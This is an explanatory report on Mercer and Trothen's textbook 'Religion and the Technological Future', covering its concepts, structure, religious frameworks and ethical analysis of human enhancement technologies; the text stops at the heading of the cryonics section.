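# Mercer and Trothen's "Religion and the Technological Future" (2021): Contents, Arguments and Reception

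## What is the book, and what is it meant to teach?

*Religion and the Technological Future: An Introduction to Biohacking, Artificial Intelligence, and Transhumanism* is an introductory university textbook by Calvin Mercer and Tracy J. Trothen. It covers technologies that might radically change human beings, and how religious people and ethicists could respond to them. Palgrave Macmillan published it in February 2021, first as an e-book and a day later in paperback, at 266 pages plus front matter. Ron Cole-Turner, a Christian theologian with a long career in biomedical ethics, wrote the foreword.

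The book's main readers are undergraduates, though Melanie Dzugan (2024), in *Reading Religion*, thinks it would also suit anyone who wants a primer. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, one of the scholars who endorsed it, had in mind college courses in ethics, religious studies, psychology and the study of science and technology, as well as classes in faith communities.

Mercer and Trothen wrote the textbook as members of a small academic field they had helped to organize. Mercer is professor of religion at East Carolina University and was the founding chair of the Human Enhancement and Transhumanism Unit of the American Academy of Religion, a large association of scholars of religion. According to East Carolina University, Mercer also co-chaired the unit from 2019 to 2021, helping to choose papers for its annual meeting. Mercer's university page also lists training in clinical psychology and about a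 decade of part-time practice. Trothen is professor of ethics at Queen's University in Ontario, with posts in the School of Religion and the School of Rehabilitation Therapy. When the book came out, Trothen was co-chair of the Academy's Artificial Intelligence Seminar.

Mercer and Trothen had already edited two collections together. *Religion and Transhumanism* (2014) has 24 chapters, including one on uploading minds to computers, one on extreme longevity in Chinese traditions, and one by Cole-Turner on spiritual enhancement. Nathan Kollar, in *Catholic Books Review*, described the contributors to *Religion and Human Enhancement* (2017) as leading Protestant, Catholic, Buddhist, Mormon and Jewish thinkers. Much of the textbook's agenda appears in these collections, but their chapters are specialist essays, and a student new to the field would have had to piece the basics together.

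### The basic concepts

The key term is "enhancement," which Mercer and Trothen define by contrast with therapy. In the fourth chapter, *Radical Human Enhancement and Ethics* (2020), they write that a therapy brings people to normal functioning or keeps them there, while an enhancement takes them beyond what we currently consider normal.

They then show that the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw. A pacemaker is a therapy because it keeps the patient alive, but it also prolongs life and makes it better, which sounds a lot like enhancement. Laser surgery that leaves someone with slightly better than 20/20 vision falls somewhere between the two. Major League Baseball players average better than 20/20, so it is unclear whether surgery that brings a player up to the league average is therapy or enhancement. Even glasses are hard to classify, because eyesight normally gets worse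 by the age of 50. Other cases are further from therapy, such as a healthy person who takes the drug modafinil to think better, or an athlete who secretly uses anabolic steroids.

Mercer and Trothen place enhancements on a continuum, with "radical" ones at the far end, where bodies and minds clearly go beyond what most people now consider normal. That boundary can move, because treatments that once shocked people often become ordinary. Transhumanists go further, arguing that humans have always used tools to extend their powers, from a twig for handling food to the adding machine, and that stopping would be abnormal. Mercer and Trothen don't settle the argument, but they concede that people will have to keep asking where a once-radical technology belongs after everyone has got used to it. Students can therefore use the definition to sort cases for now, but not to make a permanent list.

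Palgrave Macmillan's description of the book (2021) defines "biohacking" as the attempt to enhance physical, cognitive, affective (related to emotion and mood), moral and spiritual traits. This is much broader than do-it-yourself experiments on one's own body, which the word often refers to. The book's definition covers both a drug for concentration and a brain implant that is supposed to make its owner kinder.

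Mercer and Trothen introduce transhumanism in the third chapter, *Transhumanism, the Posthuman, and the Religions* (2020), as an intellectual and cultural movement whose members advocate using increasingly powerful technologies to enhance human beings radically. Transhumanists hope that these technologies will converge and let people steer human evolution and eliminate disease and aging. The movement began in the late 1980s with the philosopher Max More and a circle who called themselves extropians. More chose "extropy", meaning growth and improvement, as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics.

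The vocabulary of transhumanism is older than the movement, and part of it is religious. Cole-Turner traces it to Dante, who used the Italian word *trasumanar* for the change that Christians undergo as they rise into God's presence. The writer FM-2030 (born FM Esfandiary) seems to have been the first to use "transhuman" as an evolutionary idea, in the 1970s. Mercer and Trothen include this history because it bears on whether religions should engage with transhumanism at all. If the idea began as a Christian one, a believer who takes it up might be reclaiming a Christian idea. They describe the movement as small but growing in strength. Humanity+, the leading secular organization, had only a few thousand formal members.

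In the narrow sense, a transhuman is still a human being, but one with abilities beyond those of "normal" people. Mercer and Trothen remark that one could argue our heavy use of technology already makes us transhuman. A posthuman has changed so much that it is no longer human, and the transhuman would then be a step on the way. But Mercer and Trothen say they also use the term "transhumanism" more loosely, to include sentient beings that develop from humans until they are human in no real sense, and sentient beings that develop apart from humans altogether. An example of the latter is an advanced robot with artificial intelligence and no human ancestry.

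This is a little awkward, because one word now covers both a movement to enhance people and a class of beings that were never people. But the choice is practical. A superintelligent machine need not enhance anybody, so the narrow definition would exclude it, and a textbook with "artificial intelligence" in its subtitle could hardly leave it out.

### More's letter to Mother Nature

Mercer and Trothen recommend and quote from More's short piece *A Letter to Mother Nature* to show students what transhumanists are like. More wrote it in August 1999 and read it at EXTRO 4, a biotechnology conference in Berkeley, California. Ten years later, More was still revising it, and posted it on a blog to ask readers what worked and what didn't.

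More's piece is a polite letter to Mother Nature, written as if from grown children to a parent and signed "Your ambitious human offspring". The humans apologize for disturbing her and thank her for what she has given them, but say she has "in many ways done a poor job with the human constitution". They complain that she left them open to disease and damage, and that she makes them age and die just as they start to become wise. They propose seven amendments, which they will begin to carry out with the tools of biotechnology. They promise to act cautiously and to make her proud, and they reserve the right to amend themselves again later because they do not seek a final state of perfection.

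More's letter is a joke, which makes it a good teaching text. The pun on "constitution" turns the human body into a legal document that people drew up under particular circumstances and can revise by agreed procedure. Mercer and Trothen tell students to notice that transhumanists tend to see human nature in this way, as malleable and unfinished. A reader who thinks that God designed the body, or that the body is sacred, will probably object to the letter within its first few lines. In one of the questions at the end of the chapter, Mercer and Trothen ask students to describe More's attitude toward nature and toward our present abilities.

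### How the book is laid out

The book has eleven chapters in four parts. Part 1, "Setting the Scene", contains the first four. Chapter 1 is an introduction, and Chapter 2, "How We Biohack", surveys existing and possible technologies. Chapter 3 gives the definitions above and introduces the religious ideas students will need, which Mercer and Trothen sort mainly into monotheistic and karmic traditions.

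Chapter 4 briefly introduces applied ethics. It covers theories that judge an action by principles, theories that judge it by consequences, and virtue ethics, which is about what sort of person one ought to be. Mercer and Trothen say they rely most on virtue ethics. They also describe three ways of framing a dispute over enhancement, which they use throughout the rest of the book. People may treat it as a question about what makes us better, about the freedom to alter one's own body, or about justice.

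Mercer and Trothen illustrate the justice frame with swimming. At an international competition in 2009, athletes in full-length polyurethane suits broke 43 records, and the sport's authorities then banned the suits. Later high-technology suits that the rules allow cost $200 to $600 and wear out after about two meets. Such suits raise a problem of distribution, because some swimmers can't afford them, and a separate problem of procedure, because not every swimmer had a say in whether to permit them. The example involves no change to anyone's body, and it gives students a familiar case to reason from before they reach gene therapy or brain implants.

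Part 2, "Five Categories of Enhancements", is organized around the five kinds of trait in the definition of biohacking. Chapter 5 covers physical enhancement, especially superlongevity, a human lifespan far beyond the present maximum. Chapter 6 covers cognitive enhancement and moral bioenhancement, meaning changes to the body or brain that make people behave better. Chapter 7 covers affective and spiritual enhancement and is subtitled "Feeling Happier and More Spiritual".

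Part 3, "Special Topics: Going Beyond the Edge", covers the most speculative technologies. Chapter 8 is about cryonics, the freezing of a body or brain after death in the hope that later technology can revive it. Chapter 9 is about mind uploading, copying a person's mind into a computer so that the person might continue there. Chapter 10 is about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human in nearly every domain, which fits under the broad definition of transhumanism. Part 4 is a single concluding chapter, "Religion 2.0 and the Enhanced Technological Future".

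Dzugan reports that the chapters cover the technology first, then the religious issues, then the ethical ones. Chapters 3 and 4 depart from this order because they lay the groundwork for the others. The fixed order should help a teacher who assigns only one or two of the technology chapters, since students will know where to find the religious discussion in each. The book also has a glossary and bibliographies for further study. Steve Lemke, in *Catholic Books Review*, was surprised at how approachable the authors had made a specialized vocabulary.

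### What students have to do

Every chapter ends with discussion questions. According to David Winyard (2022), in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, most of them require students to judge whether some development would be good or bad. Those for chapter 3 are rather different, and include whether transhumanism is a religious or a secular concept and whether human beings are basically good or evil. The most interesting is how believers might reinterpret karma and reincarnation if people began to live for thousands of years. Students can't look up the answer, and have to understand the doctrine well enough to work out how a very long life would affect it.

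Chapter 4 also has exercises. In one, students list their top five values, and if they get stuck, they can think about what they would like their obituary to say. They compare lists with someone else, ask themselves whether they live by those values, and keep their answers because Mercer and Trothen return to the list when they discuss particular enhancements. In another exercise, someone covers a chair with sticky notes, and students get different totals when they count the notes from different angles and distances. The exercise teaches that everyone judges from a limited position, so Mercer and Trothen conclude that people should do ethics together and ask whose voices are missing.

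Mercer and Trothen say that they assume no previous study of religion and provide whatever background the later chapters depend on. They also say plainly that they cover only a few themes that could be useful in thinking about enhancement, rather than fully surveying the world's religions.

Mercer and Trothen also let students decide for themselves what to think of enhancement. They point out that being "supportive" of it can mean different things, such as wanting a technology for oneself or one's children, or thinking that governments should pay for the research, and that a person can hold one of these views without the other. The publisher goes further and promises that the book treats the subject "without displaying bias for or against human enhancement". That is a strong promise, given that Mercer sits on the academic advisory council of the Christian Transhumanist Association and Trothen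 is a member, as they disclose in a footnote to chapter 3. Reviewers formed their own opinions of the book's neutrality.

### The thesis

Mercer and Trothen leave students to judge each technology, but they also make an argument of their own. On page 3, in a sentence that Winyard quotes, they claim that the world's religions will either die out or thrive, depending on how they respond to enhancement technologies. On page 226 they make a milder claim, that the future of religion and the welfare of society depend "in part" on that response. The later version treats the response as one influence among others, which is much easier to believe and less alarming for believers.

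Mercer and Trothen's thesis rests on a forecast that the transhumanist movement will "almost assuredly" lead to some degree of radical enhancement, and perhaps to posthuman beings. If it does, believers will have to decide what their doctrines imply for people who live for centuries or copy their minds into machines. Mercer and Trothen expect some religious communities to adapt more readily than others. Because religion shapes many people's moral reasoning, what theologians and ordinary believers say in public could also affect which technologies governments fund and who gets to use them.

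Mercer and Trothen want religious thinkers involved soon. Lemke reads the book as a call for people with training in religion and ethics to take part while the technologies are still in early development, before anyone makes irreversible decisions. According to Lemke, Mercer and Trothen prescribe no particular path. They give a reason for urgency in their ethics chapter, where they argue that technology is not neutral because the people who fund and design it build in their own preferences, and those who arrive after the design stage have to live with the result. They make this argument about marginalized groups and call the remedy "co-design", but the argument applies just as well to religious communities. When they wrote the chapter, during the COVID-19 pandemic, they observed that no major politician on the world stage was yet talking about radical human enhancement.

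## How does the book bring the world's religions to bear on enhancement?

In chapter 3, Mercer and Trothen pick out a few beliefs about God, human beings and salvation that students can apply to various technologies. Beliefs about human beings matter most here, because nobody can judge whether a copied mind is still a person without some idea of what a person is.

### Monotheistic and karmic religions

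Mercer and Trothen sort religions by belief into monotheistic (Judaism, Christianity and Islam) and karmic (Hinduism, Buddhism, Daoism, Jainism and Sikhism). They avoid the common labels "Western" and "Eastern" because these are very broad, and because where a religion began matters less now that its followers live all over the world.

They admit that these terms are imperfect too. The five karmic religions understand karma and rebirth in different ways, and most of the karmic ideas in the book come from Hinduism and Buddhism. Confucianism and Shinto belong to neither group. Indigenous traditions and secular kinds of spirituality also fall outside both groups, though Mercer and Trothen refer to them. Sikhism is especially hard to classify, because Sikhs believe in karma and rebirth but also worship one creator God.

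### The karmic doctrines

Pantheism is the belief that God is the whole of reality. It differs from polytheism, the belief in many separate gods, because a pantheist thinks only one thing exists. On this view, even the many gods of Hinduism are manifestations of a single reality.

Pantheists use the concept of *maya*, Sanskrit for "illusion", to explain why a chair, a table and my body seem to be separate things. Mercer and Trothen compare it to a nightmare, which makes the heart race because the dreamer doesn't know it is a dream. In the same way, people mistake the apparent separateness of things for the final truth. On this view, the basic human problem is ignorance, and salvation is like waking up. Mercer and Trothen add that not every strand of the karmic religions is pantheistic. This is a large exception, since many Hindus worship a God they regard as distinct from themselves.

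In the Hindu tradition that Mercer and Trothen describe, each living being has an eternal soul, or *atman*, distinct from the body. The soul passes through a series of human, animal, heavenly or hellish lives, discarding worn-out bodies as a person discards worn-out clothes. Karma, which means "action", determines the next life. Mercer and Trothen present it as the law of cause and effect extended to morality, so that good actions lead to a rebirth closer to liberation (*moksha*). At liberation, the soul leaves the cycle and discovers that it and God were always the same.

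Buddhists believe in karma and rebirth but deny that any soul passes from one life to the next. They traditionally compare rebirth to lighting one candle from another, where the first flame causes the second but nothing passes between them. Buddhists also teach that everything is impermanent, which Mercer and Trothen connect with process theology, a Christian school based on the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead. Process theologians reason that if everything changes, God does too. Someone who believes this has less reason to treat the present human form as fixed.

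### The monotheistic doctrines

In the monotheistic religions, God creates the world and is distinct from it. Sin, rather than ignorance, cuts people off from God, and salvation means reconciliation, for example through grace or atonement. Treating any created thing as divine is idolatry.

Jews and Christians disagree among themselves about the soul. According to Mercer and Trothen, the main view in both religions is psychosomatic unity, in which a person is body and soul together. This view leads to a belief in resurrection, because God has to raise the body (in a transformed state) to save the whole person. The alternative is dualism, in which the soul is separate from the body and can live on without it. Mercer and Trothen trace Christian dualism to Greek and other outside influences, and say that many conservative Protestants now talk about resurrection while unknowingly picturing an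 immortal soul.

That makes the choice a little too stark. The Catholic Church, for example, teaches both that body and soul form a single nature and that the soul survives death and waits to rejoin the body.

Mercer and Trothen give other evidence that bodies matter to Christians. In Genesis, God calls the physical world "very good". In the incarnation, God becomes flesh in Jesus, and the early church rejected the claim that Jesus only seemed to be human. The Council of Chalcedon settled in 451 that he was fully divine and fully human. Christians also eat bread that is, literally or symbolically, the body of Christ. This emphasis could support enhancement or count against it, because if bodies are good, people have a reason to heal and perhaps improve them, but also a reason not to leave them behind.

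The nearest Christian parallel to pantheism is *theosis*, the Eastern Orthodox doctrine that God raises a person into God's own life, which Mormons also affirm. The fourth-century bishop Athanasius wrote that Christ became human so that humans might become god. Orthodox theologians try to stop short of saying that a human being becomes fully divine, which would be heresy. An Orthodox Christian can in theory go through purification, illumination and union with God in one lifetime, whereas a Hindu soul may need thousands of lives to reach liberation.

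Mercer and Trothen take a religious argument for technology from the theologian Philip Hefner, who calls human beings "created co-creators". Genesis says that God made people in God's image. If creativity is one of God's qualities, people are meant to create as well, provided they do it humbly and for good ends. Technology can then be a means of grace, like a doctor's hands. They compare this with the Jewish idea of *tikkun olam*, repairing the world. They also give the opposing view, held by some dualists, that the physical world is evil and technology is part of what God saves people from.

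### Could a person survive without a body?

Suppose engineers copy a dying person's mind into a computer, and the body then dies. The doctrines above come from the book, but their implications for this case are inferred.

Christians who accept psychosomatic unity believe that a person is body and soul together and that salvation involves a body. This seems to imply that a copy with no body would at best be part of a person, however well it talked and remembered. But psychosomatic unity alone doesn't rule out an uploaded person with an artificial body, which Lemke mentions might be possible, since Christians already expect the resurrected body to be a transformed one. The Christian Transhumanist Association leaves room for such a view. It holds that Christian faith centers on bodily resurrection, "not escape from embodiment", and that humans can't engineer the final resurrection by themselves,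 but it leaves open what makes someone the same person afterwards.

A Christian dualist can easily accept that a person could exist without a body, and so can a Catholic, at least for the time between death and resurrection. They have more difficulty accepting that a person could exist in a computer, because copying the information in a brain doesn't obviously move the soul, which might go to God while the machine runs without it.

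A Hindu who believes in the *atman*, or soul, expects it to outlast this body and many later ones. But karma determines the soul's next birth, and it's unclear why copying a mind to a computer would count as one. Even if it did, the copy would still be living in the world of illusion. Keeping one personality running for centuries would not in itself bring the soul closer to liberation.

Buddhists don't believe in a soul that could be lost in mind uploading. If one life can continue another through rebirth with nothing passing between them, perhaps a copy can continue its original in the same way. The motive for uploading is harder to reconcile with Buddhism, because copying oneself to escape death seems to express attachment to the self. In a passage quoted in chapter 3, Trothen describes Buddhists as trying to reduce suffering by loosening that attachment.

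*Personal Immortality in Transhumanism and Ancient Indian Philosophy*, by Buben, quotes the transhumanist James Hughes, who thinks that Abrahamic views of the soul and Hindu and Buddhist ideas of reincarnation can all fit some form of transhumanism. That may be right, but the answers to this question don't divide neatly between the Abrahamic religions on one side and Hinduism and Buddhism on the other. The Christian dualist and the Hindu both start from a soul that can leave the body, so they are closer to each other here than the dualist is to a Christian who believes in psychosomatic unity, or the Hindu is to a Buddhist.

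### Liberals and conservatives

Mercer and Trothen use a liberal-conservative continuum to explain why two members of the same church disagree about enhancement, which the religious grouping doesn't explain. They place fundamentalists at the conservative extreme. They describe liberals as human-centered, this-worldly, revisionist and pragmatic, and conservatives as God-centered, otherworldly, traditionalist and dogmatic.

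Liberals and conservatives differ over where God acts. Liberals think God works through the natural world and human effort, so they tend to welcome science as knowledge of creation and technology as a way of doing good. They are also readier to revise doctrine. Many conservatives see the world as a place of temptation that God redeems in spite of itself. To them, science and technology are at best the work of sinful people, with some breakthroughs by God's grace, and at worst the work of the devil.

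Mercer and Trothen say that many liberals are very cautious about enhancement, or even opposed to it, because they care about social justice and fear that the rich and powerful will control enhancements and keep the benefits. The continuum from liberal to conservative is therefore a better guide to people's reasons than to their conclusions. A liberal and a conservative might both vote against funding a brain implant, the liberal because poor people won't get it and the conservative because sinful people will misuse it.

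Mercer and Trothen predict that enhancement will produce "strange bedfellows", and their account of the soul suggests another mismatch. They associate belief in a separate soul with conservative Protestants. This doctrine makes life without a body easiest to imagine, yet conservative Protestants are the believers most wary of technology on the continuum.

Mercer and Trothen also connect the continuum to three models of how religion and science are related:

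- **Conflict.** Religion and science contradict each other, as the biologist Richard Dawkins argues. People often cite the church's punishment of Galileo, but most historians now see that dispute as largely about politics and church authority.
- **Independence.** Religion and science have separate jobs. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould defended this model, which often assigns facts to science and values to religion.
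- **Dialogue or integration.** Religion and science can inform each other. Proponents include Cole-Turner, a progressive, and Francis Collins, an evangelical who led the Human Genome Project.

Conservatives are more likely to adopt the conflict model, though Collins is an exception. The independence model is hard to apply to enhancement because someone deciding whether to alter a child's genes needs to know both what the alteration does and whether it is good.

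Mercer and Trothen say they drew these models from Christianity because the disagreements are fiercest there. They describe Hindus and Buddhists as generally comfortable with science. In their account, Hindus see all reality as divine, so learning about it is a spiritual activity, and Buddhists test beliefs against experience and look for the causes of suffering. But people can welcome science without welcoming enhancement, as liberal Christians show.

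### The Mormon and Christian transhumanists

Mercer and Trothen describe two organizations as examples of religious people who do embrace radical enhancement. The older is the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006. Its members all agree to support its *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation* (2006), though they may interpret it differently. One article of the affirmation, which Mercer and Trothen reprint, lists science and technology among the means that God has ordained for human exaltation, including immortality and resurrection.

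Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the association, goes further and argues that Mormonism requires transhumanism. In his view, God commands people to use the means that God prescribes, including science and technology. God's work is to help others become gods, and a god has a glorified, immortal body. He concludes that Mormons should use technology to help people acquire such bodies. The argument depends mainly on the claim about means, because a Mormon could accept everything else and still think that God prescribed medicine but not, say, brain implants.

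Dzugan, in Reading Religion, objects that the book doesn't explain how the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints regards the Mormon Transhumanist Association. According to the association's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is independent, and the church has no official position on transhumanism or on the association's work. Mercer and Trothen report that about 40 percent of members did not identify as Mormon. The association is small, with 1,268 members according to its *About Us* page, but it seems to have outlasted the secular Humanity+. The association's *transhumanism* page lists an article by Cannon on how Humanity+ dissolved after its membership declined.

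The Christian Transhumanist Association, founded by the software developer Micah Redding, held its first national conference in 2018. Members who sign its *Christian Transhumanist Affirmation* say that Christ calls them to help renew creation by working against "illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death". Almost any Christian doctor could agree with that, and Mercer and Trothen remark that the statement is modest enough to include cautious supporters.

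The two groups work together but have different ideas of what people should become. The Christian affirmation refers to becoming "more human". The Mormon Transhumanist Association teaches that people are literally God's children and can grow into beings of the same kind. It also holds that spirit is matter and that God has a body. This teaching is a much stronger version of *theosis* than the Orthodox one, and it removes most of the distance between creator and creature that Mercer and Trothen treat as basic to monotheism. It also makes technology easier to see as part of salvation, because if spirit is matter, engineers can in principle work on it.

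### How much space each religion gets

Christianity gets by far the most space. In chapter 3 it supplies the incarnation, *theosis*, the created co-creator, the main examples for the continuum and both associations. Judaism appears mostly through the Hebrew Bible, psychosomatic unity, *tikkun olam* and the duty to preserve life. Hinduism is the main karmic example, and Buddhism usually appears as a contrast or a variation. Daoism, Jainism and Sikhism get little more than passing mentions.

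Lemke and Dzugan both explain the imbalance by noting that Christians have written most of the religious literature on enhancement. Mercer and Trothen similarly say that scholars of Judaism and Christianity have been the most active, and say they want to widen the conversation. They could also draw on *Transhumanism and the Body*, in which Mercer and Maher (2014) had collected essays on several world religions, including a 15-page chapter called *Hinduism* (2014).

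Islam gets very little space for a religion of its size. Mercer and Trothen rely mainly on a book by Roy Jackson, and they cite his "creative and explorative" approach as a sign that Islam could contribute to the debate. Jackson calls for a Muslim Transhumanist Association and suggests an affirmation in which technology helps people move toward perfection, guided by Muhammad as the "Perfect Human" (*insan al-kamil*). A student who read only this might expect Muslims to be fairly open to enhancement.

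Later evidence from Malaysia suggests the opposite. Muhsin, Akbar and colleagues surveyed 575 Muslim undergraduates at the International Islamic University Malaysia between January and March 2025 (*Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, 2026). They asked whether it was acceptable to choose embryos for traits such as intelligence or appearance, to edit genes for intelligence, and to put chips in healthy people's brains to improve memory or intelligence.

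| Technology | Acceptable | Neutral | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing embryos | 20.5% | 24.7% | 54.8% |
| Editing genes | 14.3% | 16.5% | 69.2% |
| Brain chips | 10.1% | 14.6% | 75.3% |

About 66 percent also wanted the government to ban technologies like gene editing for Muslims on the basis of Islamic law. Men and women mostly gave similar answers, but 73 percent of women rejected gene editing, compared with 60 percent of men.

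In their written answers, students objected mainly that enhancement changes what God created. Some cited Qur'an 4:119, in which Satan promises to make people alter God's creation, and 95:4, which says that God made humans in the best form. Others cited sayings of Muhammad against tattooing and filing the teeth for beauty. Many would allow the same technologies to treat illness, so the line between therapy and enhancement, which Mercer and Trothen found hard to draw, matters religiously to these students.

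None of this depends on whether the soul can leave the body. Like Hefner, the students start from the distinction between creator and creation, but they conclude that people should leave the design alone. They also don't fit the continuum very well. Their religious objections sound conservative, but 84.7 percent expected enhancement to increase social inequality, the worry that Mercer and Trothen associate with liberals, and 57.4 percent wanted public subsidies for poorer people if the technologies became legal.

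The survey can't show what Muslims in general think, because the students were volunteers at a university that requires courses in Islamic thought and ethics, and they heard a short overview of the technologies and their possible implications in Islam before answering. Muhsin and colleagues warn against generalizing even to other Malaysian Muslims, and add that what Islamic law permits can't be settled by a survey. But the students did argue from scripture and religious law. Dzugan notes in Reading Religion that Mercer and Trothen deliberately keep religious practices of ethical deliberation in the background. For Islam, this omits much of what these students relied on.

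## What does the book say about particular technologies, including artificial intelligence?

### The ethical tools

Mercer and Trothen examine each technology through the three frames from their ethics chapter: what makes people better, what they are free to do to their own bodies, and what is just. Because the line between therapy and enhancement is so blurred, they suggest that religious people instead ask whether a technology violates the beliefs of their religion. A believer who uses this test may accept a technology that takes people far beyond normal, and may also refuse a therapy.

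One author, evidently Trothen, places the limit for Christians at the point where people stop bearing God's image. In this view, people bear God's image by valuing the interdependence of life and by using their creativity for others, especially the marginalized. The idea is attractive but hard to apply in advance. The same memory implant could make one owner more generous and another more selfish, and a regulator has to approve or ban it before knowing which effect it will have.

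Transhumanists prefer the second frame, choice. They defend "morphological freedom", the freedom to modify one's own body, and say that people may refuse a treatment but should not stop others from living 500 healthy years. Mercer and Trothen answer that such choices affect other people. A runner who takes something to increase endurance puts pressure on competitors to take it too, and may train so long that their family suffers. Mercer and Trothen prefer "relational autonomy", which treats a choice as part of a life shared with others.

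Money also limits choice, which leads to the third frame, justice. Luxturna, a gene therapy for one type of congenital blindness, costs about $850,000. Hardly anyone objects to curing blindness, yet many people could never afford the treatment, so there is little reason to expect fairer access to enhancements. Mercer and Trothen report a fear that enhanced and unenhanced people will become two classes, and that countries with big drug and technology companies will pull further ahead. They warn on page 202, in a passage Dzugan quotes in Reading Religion, that "as long as the world is unjust", new technologies may perpetuate and amplify the values behind the injustice. Cheaper treatments would not remove this danger, because it comes partly from the people who design the technologies.

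Mercer and Trothen use two further terms, "precautionary" and "proactionary", for attitudes to risk. A precautionary person goes slowly when the dangers of a treatment are unknown or suspected. A proactionary person accepts some possible harm to get a likely benefit sooner. Max More apparently coined "proactionary" to counter the precautionary principle, and the bioethicist John Harris defends the attitude by arguing that "therapy delayed is therapy denied". Both attitudes appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people were willing to take a vaccine before it had gone through all the usual trials and others wanted to wait.

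Lemke misreads "precautionary" and "proactionary" as degrees of enhancement, so that a knee replacement is precautionary and mind uploading is proactionary. But a person can be proactionary about an ordinary vaccine and precautionary about uploading. The theologian Ted Peters, for example, does not oppose radical enhancement but wants people to move carefully because they are sinful. In an essay on gene editing in *Religion and the New Technologies*, edited by Herzfeld (2017), Peters compares the precautionary principle to a yellow traffic light, at which a driver pauses and then proceeds while watching for potholes.

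### Living longer

The main physical enhancement in the book is superlongevity. In one route Lemke describes, doctors replace worn-out body parts much as mechanics replace car parts, and patients hope to live until the remaining diseases can be cured.

The religious difficulty is partly about vocabulary. On page 72, which Reading Religion also quotes, Mercer and Trothen explain that enthusiasts used to talk about "immortality", but some believers resisted the idea of getting it from technology rather than from God. The advocates needed public support for their research, so most of them now use more measured terms. The change was tactical, but the new terms are also more accurate, since someone who never aged could still die in a car crash. Mercer and Trothen add that even the milder terms carry a judgment, and they find "prolongevity" more favorable than "extreme longevity".

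The ethical issue is who should get life-extending treatment. Mercer and Trothen illustrate it with two kinds of utilitarian, who both want the greatest good for the greatest number. A rule utilitarian looks for a general policy. That policy might put most people's basic needs first but include some limited funding for life-extending medicines, because they reduce the suffering and cost of old age. An act utilitarian decides case by case, and might give an expensive treatment to someone who is making dramatic contributions to science or politics. Liberation theologians object that utilitarians neglect people at the margins. The objection seems stronger against the act utilitarian, because people with distinguished careers have usually had advantages already.

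### Becoming smarter and more moral

In their chapter *Cognitive Enhancement and Moral Bioenhancement*, Mercer and Trothen (2020) describe cognitive technologies that range from dubious supplements to implants. One of their main examples is transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current through the scalp. Athletes are interested in tDCS because it can make exhaustion easier to ignore. Sellers also claim that it improves memory, attention and mathematics, which is more doubtful. Mercer and Trothen list seizures, headaches and possible personality changes among the risks. They wrongly describe electroencephalography (EEG) as a way of stimulating the brain, when it only records the brain's electrical activity.

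The religious issue is the difference between knowledge and wisdom. A drug or an electric current might improve memory and processing speed, but the religions value insight, judgment and self-knowledge, and expect people to acquire them through years of study with a teacher. Mercer and Trothen ask whether wisdom from a pill would be the same thing, and leave the religions to answer. They add, a little apologetically, that clergy earn their living partly by teaching. If a technology could replace that teaching, some clergy might oppose it for economic reasons, perhaps without realizing it, and object in theological terms.

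The ethical issue is which abilities to enhance. Mercer and Trothen fear that people will pay for better logic and memory and neglect emotional intelligence, creativity and moral insight. They describe a young man with Asperger's syndrome whose very high IQ, they say, made it harder for him to get on with his peers. The case is weak evidence, because Asperger's itself involves social difficulties, but their general point that people who think better do not necessarily behave better is convincing without this example.

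It also leads to the case for moral bioenhancement. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* that people are gaining the power to do enormous harm and risk catastrophe unless they become more altruistic and just. Mercer and Trothen give the example of small armed drones that recognize faces and kill without a human operator. They report that most scholars who have replied to Persson and Savulescu consider moral bioenhancement too complex, too dangerous and unlikely to happen.

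The hormone oxytocin, one candidate drug for moral enhancement, increases trust and empathy, but mainly toward people the user already sees as close, and it may make the user more suspicious of everyone else. Persson and Savulescu worry about mass destruction, and a drug that strengthened group loyalty could increase that risk. They accept that moral education would have to continue alongside any drug, so that people also learn to reject race and sex as reasons for treating others differently.

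Even a drug without this defect would have to suit the person and the situation. Someone who is already too self-sacrificing doesn't need more altruism, and people sometimes need to stand up to a bully. Mercer and Trothen also imagine a violent nursing-home resident with dementia and a pill that reduces aggression. They suggest that perhaps some of the staff and managers should take something to increase their compassion. Trothen addressed these questions in a separate article, *Moral Bioenhancement through an Intersectional Theo-Ethical Lens* (2017), which, as Herzfeld summarizes it, raises the question of what moral wisdom is and where it resides.

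Replacing effort with a pill is a particular problem for religious people. Right effort is part of the Buddhist eightfold path, and in the karmic religions good effort helps determine the next rebirth. It is unclear what karma a person earns by taking a pill rather than making the effort. Mercer and Trothen also think believers may instead welcome a faster way to a devout life.

The main ethical objection is about free choice. Harris argues that people must be free to fail for their good actions to count as virtuous. Lemke similarly objects that a module in the brain might change what someone does without making the person more moral. James Hughes replies that neurological barriers keep some people from acting on their own values, and that removing such a barrier would make them more authentic.

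Both positions are plausible because they apply to different technologies. An implant that made it impossible to hit anyone would take away the freedom Harris wants to keep. A drug that reduced impulsive aggression would leave its users able to hit someone, but give them more time to decide. Compulsory treatment also raises a worry about consent. Mercer and Trothen note that the people who volunteer for moral enhancement will probably be those who need it least, and consider putting a drug for it in the tap water, like fluoride. Even if the people who drank it could still choose between good and evil, they would not have agreed to the change in their character.

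### Feeling happier and more spiritual

Affective and spiritual enhancements overlap with moral ones. Mercer and Trothen mention research on reducing fear and preventing traumatic memories, which could count as both moral and affective enhancement. They also describe Pepper, a humanoid robot that detects emotions and keeps patients company at a Toronto hospital. They think it might help people who are in pain or afraid, but not replace human touch.

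A drug that removed fear and distress would be hard to fit into Buddhism as Mercer and Trothen describe it, because someone could take the drug and go on craving as before. It would also raise an ethical problem, because unpleasant feelings can be useful. They make this argument about pain. Scientists might one day edit out a protein involved in feeling pain, which would help an injured soldier keep going, but a person who felt no pain might also fail to notice it in others. The argument also applies to fear and guilt, and armies would be among the most likely buyers of a drug that removed them.

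Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin are an obvious candidate for spiritual enhancement, since many volunteers in clinical studies have reported mystical experiences after taking them. Mercer and Trothen ask whether wisdom from a pill is the same as wisdom reached through long discipline, and a believer could ask the same about these experiences. Spiritual enhancement is ethically appealing because spirituality, unlike oxytocin, is associated with kindness to strangers as well as to friends and family. But this may be because kind people are drawn to spirituality, so making people more spiritual might not make them kinder.

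### Cryonics

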